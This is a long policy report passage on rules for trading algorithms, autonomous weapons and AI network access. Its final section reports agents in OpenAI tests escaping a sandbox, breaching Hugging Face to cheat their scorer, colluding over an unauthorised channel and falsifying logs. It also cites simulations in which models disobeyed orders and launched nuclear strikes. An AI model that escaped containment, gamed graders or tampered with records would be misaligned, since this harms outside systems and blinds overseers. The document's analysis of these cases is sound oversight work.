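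How much the fund manager's program contributed is still disputed. The futures exchange objected that the program made up only a small part of the selling. US prosecutors later charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders that day without intending to carry them out, and he pleaded guilty in 2016.

### Knight Capital, and limits on each firm

In November 2010 the SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. It requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have automatic controls that block an order before it goes out if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks wrong. The broker, not its customers, must control these checks.

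Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, was already subject to the rule when it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the company, a technician had copied new software to only seven of Knight's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and a signal in the new orders switched it back on. The function was designed to stop sending orders once a customer's request was filled, but Knight had moved the counter that triggered the stop in 2005. As a result, it kept sending orders and produced about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

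Knight's systems sent employees 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. During the trading, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the fault to them. Knight had set a position limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. In its first penalty under the rule, the SEC fined Knight $12 million.

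The EU's MiFID II, its main law on financial markets, has required a stop function since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unfilled orders immediately, at every exchange it uses. It must also set maximum order sizes and price limits in advance. A stop function would have saved Knight a great deal of money, but it can't reverse trades that have already gone through. When Knight stopped, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own, and it still had to close both positions.

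Citigroup's London trading arm was subject to the British version of these rules on May 2, 2022, when a trader trying to sell $58 million of shares typed the number into the wrong field. The computer created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's automatic limits blocked $255 billion of it, and the remaining $189 billion went to a trading algorithm. The algorithm sold $1.4 billion of shares across Europe before the trader cancelled the rest, causing a brief, sharp fall in Nordic share prices.

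The hard limits and the cancellation both partly worked. The weakest control was a pop-up window that relied on the trader's attention. It listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader could dismiss them all at once. British regulators fined the firm about £62 million in 2024.

### Halting the whole market

Controls at one firm can't stop a fall that many firms cause together. The United States has had market-wide trading halts since the crash of 1987, but they did not trigger on May 6, 2010, because the Dow Jones index fell by about 9% at its worst and the lowest threshold was 10%. Regulators lowered the thresholds in 2013. They also added price bands for single shares. Trading in a share pauses for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds.

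| | United States, since 2013 | China, January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Index | S&P 500 | CSI 300 |
| 15-minute halt | Fall of 7%, and again at 13% (neither applies after 3:25 p.m.) | Move of 5% |
| Market closes for the day | Fall of 20% | Move of 7% |

The American thresholds were first tested at the start of the pandemic. The index fell by 7% on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. On March 16 the halt came within seconds of the opening bell, and the index still ended the day 12% down. On March 18 it recovered some of its losses. The fall did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the halts had worked as intended, but nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without them.

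China's stock market circuit breaker lasted four trading days. On January 4, 2016, the first day it applied, the market fell by 5% and trading paused. A few minutes after trading resumed, the fall reached 7%. On January 7 the same thing happened within half an hour of the opening. The regulator suspended the rule that evening and said its harm had outweighed its benefits.

The regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which an approaching halt speeds up the selling that triggers it. Subrahmanyam had explained the logic in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Suppose a fund has to raise cash by this evening and would normally sell in small lots all afternoon. If the market is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, waiting could mean selling nothing, so the fund sells everything now. When enough funds do this, the fall reaches 7%. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov,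 Wang and Xing reach a similar result with investors who have borrowed to buy shares. These investors must sell to cut their debts before a closure leaves them unable to trade, which makes the closure more likely.

The narrow gap between China's two thresholds probably contributed to the selling. Once trading resumed after a 5% fall, a further drop of two percentage points would leave investors unable to trade for the rest of the day. In the United States, trading first pauses after a 7% fall and stops for the day only after a 20% fall. The halts were probably not the only cause of the selling in China, though, because the CSI 300 fell by about another tenth between the end of the rule and the end of January 2016.

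### What a general-purpose agent lacks

The rules for driverless cars and trading programs both depend on an operator whom the authorities can identify and exclude. California could suspend Cruise because Cruise needed a permit, and an exchange can refuse a broker's orders. But anyone with an account can start an AI agent that browses the web, writes code and sends emails. The company behind the model can block that user, but usually neither the company nor the user holds a licence that a regulator could withdraw.

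They also depend on **records that outsiders can count**. Exchanges record every order to a fraction of a second, which let the SEC trace Knight's 4 million trades to one server. Driverless cars have crash reports, and Waymo's also have mileage figures. AI companies keep logs of what agents do, but no general rule requires them to publish ordinary failures along with the number of tasks attempted. Outsiders therefore can't calculate an agent's error rate, just as they can't calculate Cruise's crash rate.

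**A safe state to fall back to** is the hardest of these conditions to reproduce for a general agent. A car can stop at the roadside, though the Cruise crash showed that getting there can be dangerous. A trading firm can cancel its open orders but keeps whatever it has already bought. A general agent has no standard equivalent because it may be halfway through a task that is unsafe to abandon. Article 14's stop button and duties on AI developers to be able to shut a system down have the same problem.

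Conditions like those on trading programs are easier to apply to an AI agent with a narrow job. If an agent only pays invoices through a single bank, the bank can cap each payment and the daily total, record every transfer and freeze the account, much as Rule 15c3-5 requires of brokers. If the agent also has a web browser and an account at a second bank, the first bank's limits no longer cover everything it can do.

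## Autonomous weapons

No authority licenses an army's weapons the way regulators license robotaxis, so limits on autonomous weapons have to come from the army's own orders, its national legislature or treaties its government chooses to join. Governments agreed in 2013 to discuss these weapons in Geneva. In November 2026 they gave themselves two more years to write a text, without deciding whether it will be binding.

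### Testing the definition

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has switched it on. Government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, provisionally agreed on a fuller definition in the CCW GGE (2025) draft. It covers any weapon system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person set the parameters of its targets beforehand.

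It is unclear whether a landmine counts as an autonomous weapon. On a loose reading it does, because it needs no operator and nobody chooses the person who steps on it. But a pressure plate can't tell a soldier from a child, so it is hard to say that a mine identifies a target. The question doesn't arise under the American rules, which exclude mines by name, and other treaties deal with mines.

A ship's close-in defence gun fits the definition well. In automatic mode, the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that many navies carry, can detect an incoming missile, classify it as a threat and fire. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 5 kilometres away leaves the crew about 17 seconds to respond. The gun normally shoots at objects rather than people, but that does not exempt it, because the chair of the talks proposed that "lethal" should mean only that a weapon is capable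 of killing, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

A loitering drone circles over an area and then dives onto a target. Whether a person or the drone selects the target depends on the software. If an operator watches the video and picks out a lorry, a person has selected the target, even if the radio link then fails and the software steers the last kilometre. If the operator instead marks out ten square kilometres and sets the drone to strike anything that looks like a tank, the drone selects the target.

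One drone may offer all of these settings. The draft covers systems that "can" select a target, so a drone with the search setting qualifies even if its crew never uses it. An inspector could not see the setting from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors could measure neutrons to tell apart two Russian missiles that looked identical, only one of which was banned. Inspectors have nothing comparable to measure in an AI system.

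### Human control and human judgment

Campaigners want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but the phrase usually means that a person knows what the weapon will attack, limits where and for how long it operates, and can stop it. The United States instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before launch, for example by checking that an area contains only enemy tanks before sending in a drone set to search for targets. The word "appropriate" allows the level of judgment to vary with the weapon and the situation.

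The US government defended its wording in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, arguing that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve every strike has control but exercises hardly any judgment. Green's research on people who oversee government algorithms supports that argument. But a judgment made before launch can go out of date if, for example, a bus full of farmers drives into the area an hour later.

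The experts in Geneva combined the two phrases. Their draft called for "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint, and the report they adopted in September 2026 refers to "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey declared at the time that the words set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires and permits

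The US Defense Department regulates these weapons under Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to interfere with it. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. Senior officials must approve it before formal development begins and again before troops use it.

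The directive doesn't ban any type of autonomous weapon, so even one that searches for people and attacks them could pass the senior review. Guns such as the Phalanx can skip the review if a person supervises them, they defend a crewed ship or base against attacks that leave little time to react, and they do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for an urgent military need.

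The department can change the directive without asking Congress. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, according to 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Washington Post report. No new version was public by late September, so the 2023 text is the latest known version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the department's definitions instead of replacing them.

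### Bills to put human authority into statute

Some Democrats in Congress want limits that the Pentagon can't rewrite. They acted after a dispute in early 2026 between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic reportedly refused to remove restrictions that barred the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk and signed contracts with most of its large competitors.

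Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the Human Authority in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act in June 2026. According to Developments Today's *New Legislation Targets Autonomous Weapons*, which summarises reporting by Gizmodo, the bill would require a human commander to authorise any lethal action by an autonomous system and require the military to keep detailed records of how it selected targets. It would also protect whistleblowers and ban the use of AI in nuclear command and control.

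Authorising "any lethal action" could mean approving each strike or approving a mission in which a drone then makes several strikes. Requiring approval for each strike would rule out the drone's search setting, while requiring it only for the mission would allow that setting and add little to commanders' existing duties under Directive 3000.09.

Democratic Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act in March 2026. It addresses much the same issues: lethal force without human authorisation, domestic surveillance and nuclear launch. Republicans control both chambers, and any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

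### Twelve years of meetings under a consensus rule

The CCW is a framework to which its parties add protocols on particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. The latest protocol dates from 2003. The treaty has 128 parties, and they decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

After the 2013 decision, experts met informally in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A formal expert group then took over. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026, as given in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, was to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". Under the mandate, the group was not to prejudge whether that instrument would be, for example, a binding protocol or a voluntary declaration.

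Support for starting negotiations grew, but the published counts measure different things. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports a vote in a UN General Assembly committee. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counts positions on a binding text, and according to the legal news site Jurist, its figure includes states that are only open to negotiating one.

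| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| September 2026 | More than 70 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| October 29, 2026 | 163 | A resolution calling for negotiations on "an instrument" |
| November 2026 | 98 | A binding instrument, or being open to negotiating one |

The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against the October resolution, and nine countries abstained. The 163 votes in favour overstate support for a treaty, because the resolution's wording would also fit a voluntary text.

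The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report contained an agreed definition, which the American delegation praised as an advance that had "long eluded" the talks. On the last day, the United States and Russia forced the group to drop a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), another summary of the Washington Post's reporting. The last day's changes also removed references to ethics and to predictable and reliable operation. Each of the two countries brought about ten lawyers to a closed meeting, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

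### The case for and against a binding treaty

A week after the expert group finished, governments explained their positions at a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' machine-made transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia argued that humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said these weapons could reduce the harm done in war. It accepted that human control matters but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

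The American delegation said legal questions remained open, such as when a modified weapon needs a new review. It proposed several more years of work, with specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. India did not want rules that would hold back legitimate research or stigmatise the technology, and it noted that states face different security threats. Singapore shared the aim of binding rules but warned that a treaty would have little effect if the states best able to build the weapons did not join.

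Austria replied that without common rules each country would interpret the law in its own way, and that another round of discussion would resolve nothing. Brazil, Mexico, South Africa and New Zealand also asked for negotiations. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people and allowing the others to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC 2026). Those weapons could not attack a bridge just because an army was using it.

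Supporters and opponents of a new treaty both accept that attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must call off an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. They disagree about whether these rules are precise enough for a machine that acts hours after its last instruction. Suppose a commander checks an area and launches a drone at nine o'clock to search for targets, and at eleven it strikes a bus carrying farmers. Existing law does not state how long the commander's check remains valid. Russia would let each army decide, while a treaty could set a time limit for everyone.

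Singapore's objection is harder to answer, because a treaty without the United States and Russia would not bind two of the main military powers. But waiting for their agreement gives them a veto over the treaty's content, which is how the September report lost its safeguards.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties met in Geneva on November 16 to decide what should follow the expert group's report. A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the first day, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol by the end of 2027. Peru's ambassador, who chaired the relevant committee, had offered a slower schedule ending in 2028.

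A clear majority backed the 2028 plan early in the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was weakened. Løvold favours a treaty, but the conference president confirmed that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate".

| Stage | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| October 23, Peru's draft | Negotiate a protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening, November 19 | "Negotiate", or "consider and formulate", a protocol or "instrument or instruments" |
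| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. It also objected to the mention of prohibitions and restrictions. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist.

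Under the adopted mandate, the expert group will write the text in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Any one party can block a protocol at that point. If none does, states will still have to ratify it, so this process cannot produce a binding rule before 2028.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, told reporters that states had "agreed to launch the elaboration of an international instrument", according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Switzerland called the result a significant step forward, but Stop Killer Robots called it watered down. Løvold concluded that states serious about a treaty would have to pursue one elsewhere. South Africa, which wants negotiations, had warned in September that moving to another forum would deepen divisions.

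### Who decides to launch a nuclear weapon

Governments have found it easier to promise human control over nuclear weapons. The American defence act of December 2024 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, but attaches no penalty. A month earlier, Presidents Biden and Xi had affirmed that humans should keep control over that decision. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting, but they signed no agreement and set up no way to check compliance.

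After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account did say that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", which is broader than the 2024 sentence and commits neither side to anything specific about nuclear launch.

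These promises all cover the final decision to launch, but software can also affect what a president knows when making it. Fujimoto and Benz describe an American strategy to connect nuclear command to a wider military network in which AI sorts incoming information and speeds up commanders' decisions. A president with ten minutes to respond to a false warning of attack would still control the launch, as the promises require. The HALO Act's ban on AI in nuclear command and control would cover such software if courts read it literally.

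Fujimoto and Benz also review experiments in which language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five models in a 2024 study escalated the conflicts, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a 2025 study of 12 newer models, some disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched strikes. Both studies tested models that are now old, and only in simulations, so they are weak evidence about the systems armed forces use today.

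### What armies do

There is little public evidence of weapons that choose their own human targets. In 2021 a UN panel reported that armed groups in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones that could attack without a link to an operator, but it did not document a death from such an attack.

In Ukraine, an operator commonly picks the target and the drone then steers itself through the final approach, which defeats jamming. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These drones fall outside the experts' definition because a person still selects the target. They would fall inside it if they could also search for targets themselves, and widespread jamming gives both armies a strong reason to add that ability.

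The best-known case from Gaza also falls outside the definition. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told the magazine that they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, a human approved every strike, but the approval was close to a formality. The requirement for humans to review targets that AI selects, which the United States and Russia removed in September 2026, addressed this kind of system. It would still have needed a standard for the review, since a 20-second check could have met the requirement.

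In its case for a treaty, Stop Killer Robots (2026) cites the reporting on Ukraine and Gaza and a Bloomberg report that American forces relied on AI to speed up operations against Iran.

There is little sign that the talks have slowed any of this. They have produced no binding rule, and the main American safeguard, Directive 3000.09, dates from 2012, a year before countries agreed to hold the talks. They have produced a shared definition, and even Russia now endorses human control in principle. The talks may also have discouraged some armies from fielding weapons that seek out and attack people, though nobody can confirm it.

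Spending and organisation are moving towards more autonomy. On September 30, 2026, less than four weeks after the experts adopted their report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reports that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system too slow for the technology. An internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

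## Limits on what an AI system may connect to

Rules on driverless cars and autonomous weapons limit what a machine may do without a person. A limit on what a system may connect to can work even when nobody is watching, provided the barrier enforcing it holds, but one of OpenAI's barriers failed in July 2026.

### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computers, and had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The tests ran in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used the flaw to reach the internet, and then entered Hugging Face's systems.

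Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, describes an attack that an autonomous agent system carried out from start to finish. The company detected the attack but did not know whose agents had carried it out. The agents accessed some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It reported the attack to law enforcement. On July 20, OpenAI linked the attack to its own tests, and it announced this the next day.

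Press accounts give different numbers because some count models and others count agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions two models, while SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* counts agents. One model can run as thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. The agent counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). These three outside researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days.

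| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 2 | Models involved in the attack on Hugging Face: GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which did most of it |
| Tens of thousands | Agents that OpenAI launched in the tests |
| About 1,200 | Agents that used a shared message board they were not supposed to have |
| About 700 | Agents that took part in the attack |
| More than 17,000 | Recorded events in Hugging Face's log of the attack |

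Another internal model broke into OpenAI's own systems on July 19, but it had no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

The agents were trying to pass their test, and part of the test may have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI concluded that the agents went to Hugging Face for the answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for details of the automatic scorer so they could trick it into passing them.

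OpenAI had earlier chances to notice. Agents began leaving notes for each other in the package service in May, and by May 26 some had used it to reach the internet. On June 27 an alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. The agents' traffic took the service down on July 4. OpenAI blocked the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

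Other developers had similar incidents that summer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers escaped test environments, faked results or acted against their users' intentions.

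An inspector with a checklist could have caught Anthropic's error, because a supposedly closed test had an open connection. But the inspector might well have passed OpenAI's sandbox on July 7, since nobody yet knew about the flaw the agents used the next day.

### The law that applied

OpenAI itself chose the restrictions on its sandbox. No law in force appears to limit the network access of AI systems in general.

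Among laws aimed at AI developers, California's SB 53 comes nearest to limiting what an AI system may connect to. It requires large developers to have a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer chooses the measures, so OpenAI, for example, can decide whether a model under test may reach the internet. SB 53 also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to defeat its controls, though it is debatable whether tricking an automatic scorer qualifies.

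Hacking laws protect Hugging Face's computers, but legislators wrote them for people who intend to break in. After OpenAI's announcement, it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. Two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. The incident is named in the bill as an example, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, but the bill is about slowing or stopping a system.

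### How nuclear plants and power grids do it

The closest legal equivalents protect a particular kind of machine from any software that might reach it. The American regulation 10 CFR 73.54, adopted in 2009, requires nuclear plant operators to guard against cyberattacks on computers important to safety, security and emergency response. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes one way to comply, which is to arrange networks in rings and let data flow only outwards from the innermost ones.

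Plants can enforce this with a data diode, a device that has a transmitter on one side and a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back through it. An AI system on the office network could read the reactor's temperature through the diode but could not send the reactor a command, however good it was at breaking into software.

Grid operators can't isolate their systems so completely, because they have to control substations remotely. The NERC CIP standards, which are mandatory for the main North American power grid, require them to set up an electronic perimeter around their important control systems. They must record a reason for each kind of traffic they let through and block everything else by default. Staff who log in from outside must go through an intermediate computer and prove their identity in more than one way. Connecting an AI agent to those systems from outside the perimeter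 would require a documented reason, as it would for any other software.

Some well-known cases give an idea of how well isolation holds.

| Case | Barrier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse nuclear plant, Ohio, 2003 | Firewall | A computer worm came in over a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. A safety display failed for nearly five hours, while the reactor was already shut down |
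| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran, around 2010 | No internet connection | The Stuxnet program, probably carried in on USB drives, destroyed an estimated 1,000 centrifuges |
| Ukrainian power distributors, 2015 | Firewalls around the control network | Attackers logged in remotely with stolen staff credentials. About 225,000 customers lost power |
| Wolf Creek nuclear plant, Kansas, 2017 | Controls kept off the office network | Russian hackers got into the office network. There is no public evidence that they reached the controls |

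Wolf Creek is the only case that tests the 2009 regulation, and the barrier held there. In the other three cases, the attackers or their programs used a route left open for ordinary work. OpenAI's package service was such a route.

Compliance is also patchy. In 2019 NERC, which writes the grid standards, announced a $10 million penalty against a utility for 127 violations, 13 of which it rated a serious risk. Press reports identified the utility as Duke Energy. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because nobody publishes a count of the attacks that isolation stopped.

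The rules for plants and grids are designed to keep intruders out, but an AI developer has to stop a system from reaching outside its sandbox. A diode that only let data into the sandbox would allow software packages to arrive, but the agent could not send a request for one. The developer would have to guess which packages the agent needs and load them in advance. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment and at first blocked all outgoing traffic, which slowed its research.

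### Narrower rules on cars, office computers and infrastructure

A US Commerce Department rule that took effect in March 2025 restricts Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars. It covers the parts that link a car to outside networks and the software that lets it drive itself. From model year 2027, manufacturers and importers may not sell passenger cars containing such software if a company under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction supplied it. A ban on the communications hardware follows in model year 2030. The department feared that a foreign supplier could collect data on drivers or take control of cars remotely. But the rule restricts only suppliers, so an American company may sell a self-driving system with the same connections.

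Chinese authorities have used warnings and internal instructions. In February 2026 the industry ministry warned about OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that runs on a user's computer and can use its files and accounts. The ministry advised organisations to check whether their copies were open to the public internet. In March, Bloomberg reported that the authorities had told government agencies and state-owned companies, including large banks, not to install OpenClaw on office computers. This keeps the agent off the machines that hold the sensitive accounts, but private companies and individuals could still use it.

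As introduced, Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required operators of critical infrastructure controlled by AI, such as power stations, to be able to disconnect the AI and return the controls to people "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to test a fallback plan every year. Legislators removed both duties before the bill became law. The governor signed it on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025).

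The law in force, Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires only a reasonable risk management policy, which the operator writes after the AI is running. It sets no deadline or penalty. The standards that operators must consider include "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001. The duty applies only to AI that makes or substantially influences a "consequential decision", which Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) does not define.

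The same act makes connection limits harder to adopt. It requires state and local restrictions on the private use of computing to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest, and it defines computing to include networks and algorithms. A Montana county that wanted to keep AI agents off a private power company's network would have to meet that test.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

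Website owners may want to keep AI agents out even when legislatures do not. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can find and buy products on Amazon for the user. In March 2026 Amazon won a court order barring the assistant from its customers' accounts. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order on August 4.

The ruling depends on who "accesses" Amazon's computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), Perplexity's assistant, Comet, runs on the shopper's own machine. It sends pictures of the page to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

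The court therefore held that the shopper accesses Amazon and that the assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Amazon's claim under California's hacking law failed for the same reason. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the judges also worried that Amazon's reading could turn ordinary shoppers into criminals for using an agent.

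The court limited its holding to this assistant and the evidence so far, left other claims open, and noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. A court might rule differently on an agent that runs on its developer's servers and contacts a shop directly. In a comment published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks what happens to the users if Perplexity is not liable, since Amazon could in theory sue them.

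The reasoning also poorly fits the Hugging Face incident. A shopper tells Comet what to buy, but nobody at OpenAI told the agents to enter Hugging Face. If an agent is only a tool and no person intended the access, it is hard to say who broke the hacking law.

On September 10 the Ninth Circuit rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint against Perplexity on September 21 that relies more on contract law than on hacking law (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Shoppers who sent Muse to Amazon saw a notice that an "unauthorized AI agent" violated the conditions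 they had agreed to.

For now, each site's terms and its ability to recognise shopping agents mostly determine where those agents may go. Shops have commercial reasons to restrict them. Amazon, for example, complains that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The Ninth Circuit thought an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

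### Identifiers and logs

A website can apply different rules to AI agents only if it can tell them from people. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving agents identifiers, monitoring their activity in real time, and having deployers keep logs of what the agents do. An identifier could show a website that it is dealing with an agent and include details such as which model the agent runs on and who is responsible for it. A bank might then let a known company's agent check balances but not make transfers.

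Agent developers have a reason not to label their agents, because a labelled agent is easy to block. Amazon complained in its lawsuit that Perplexity's assistant did not identify itself, and it makes the same complaint about Muse, according to Constantin. A law could require labels, but if sites then blocked every labelled agent except their own, the law would mainly protect the largest sites from competition. It would probably also need a rule on when a site may block labelled agents.

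Identifiers would have done little to stop the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were using other people's credentials, and an agent that has escaped its sandbox can omit its identifier. Even so, a reliable record of outgoing traffic at OpenAI might have helped the two companies connect their investigations before July 20.

Logs help only if the agent can't change them. In about 7% of the transcripts they examined, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of the record, always on a small scale, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. Either way, a legal duty to keep logs should probably cover where a company records them. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically, but this duty has been postponed along with Article 14. General-purpose agents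 also often don't count as high-risk.

### Risks that appear only between agents

Testing agents one at a time can miss what they do together. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond and colleagues, 2025) divides the possible failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. In a 2020 simulation by the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues, simple pricing programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating or being instructed to collude.

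The OpenAI agents are the best-documented real case. Wijk and colleagues concluded that together they reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

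OpenAI attributes this partly to training. It trained its models to work together through an official tool, and some learned to improvise their own channels when the tool was switched off. Over one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data that other agents were not meant to have, rose sharply.

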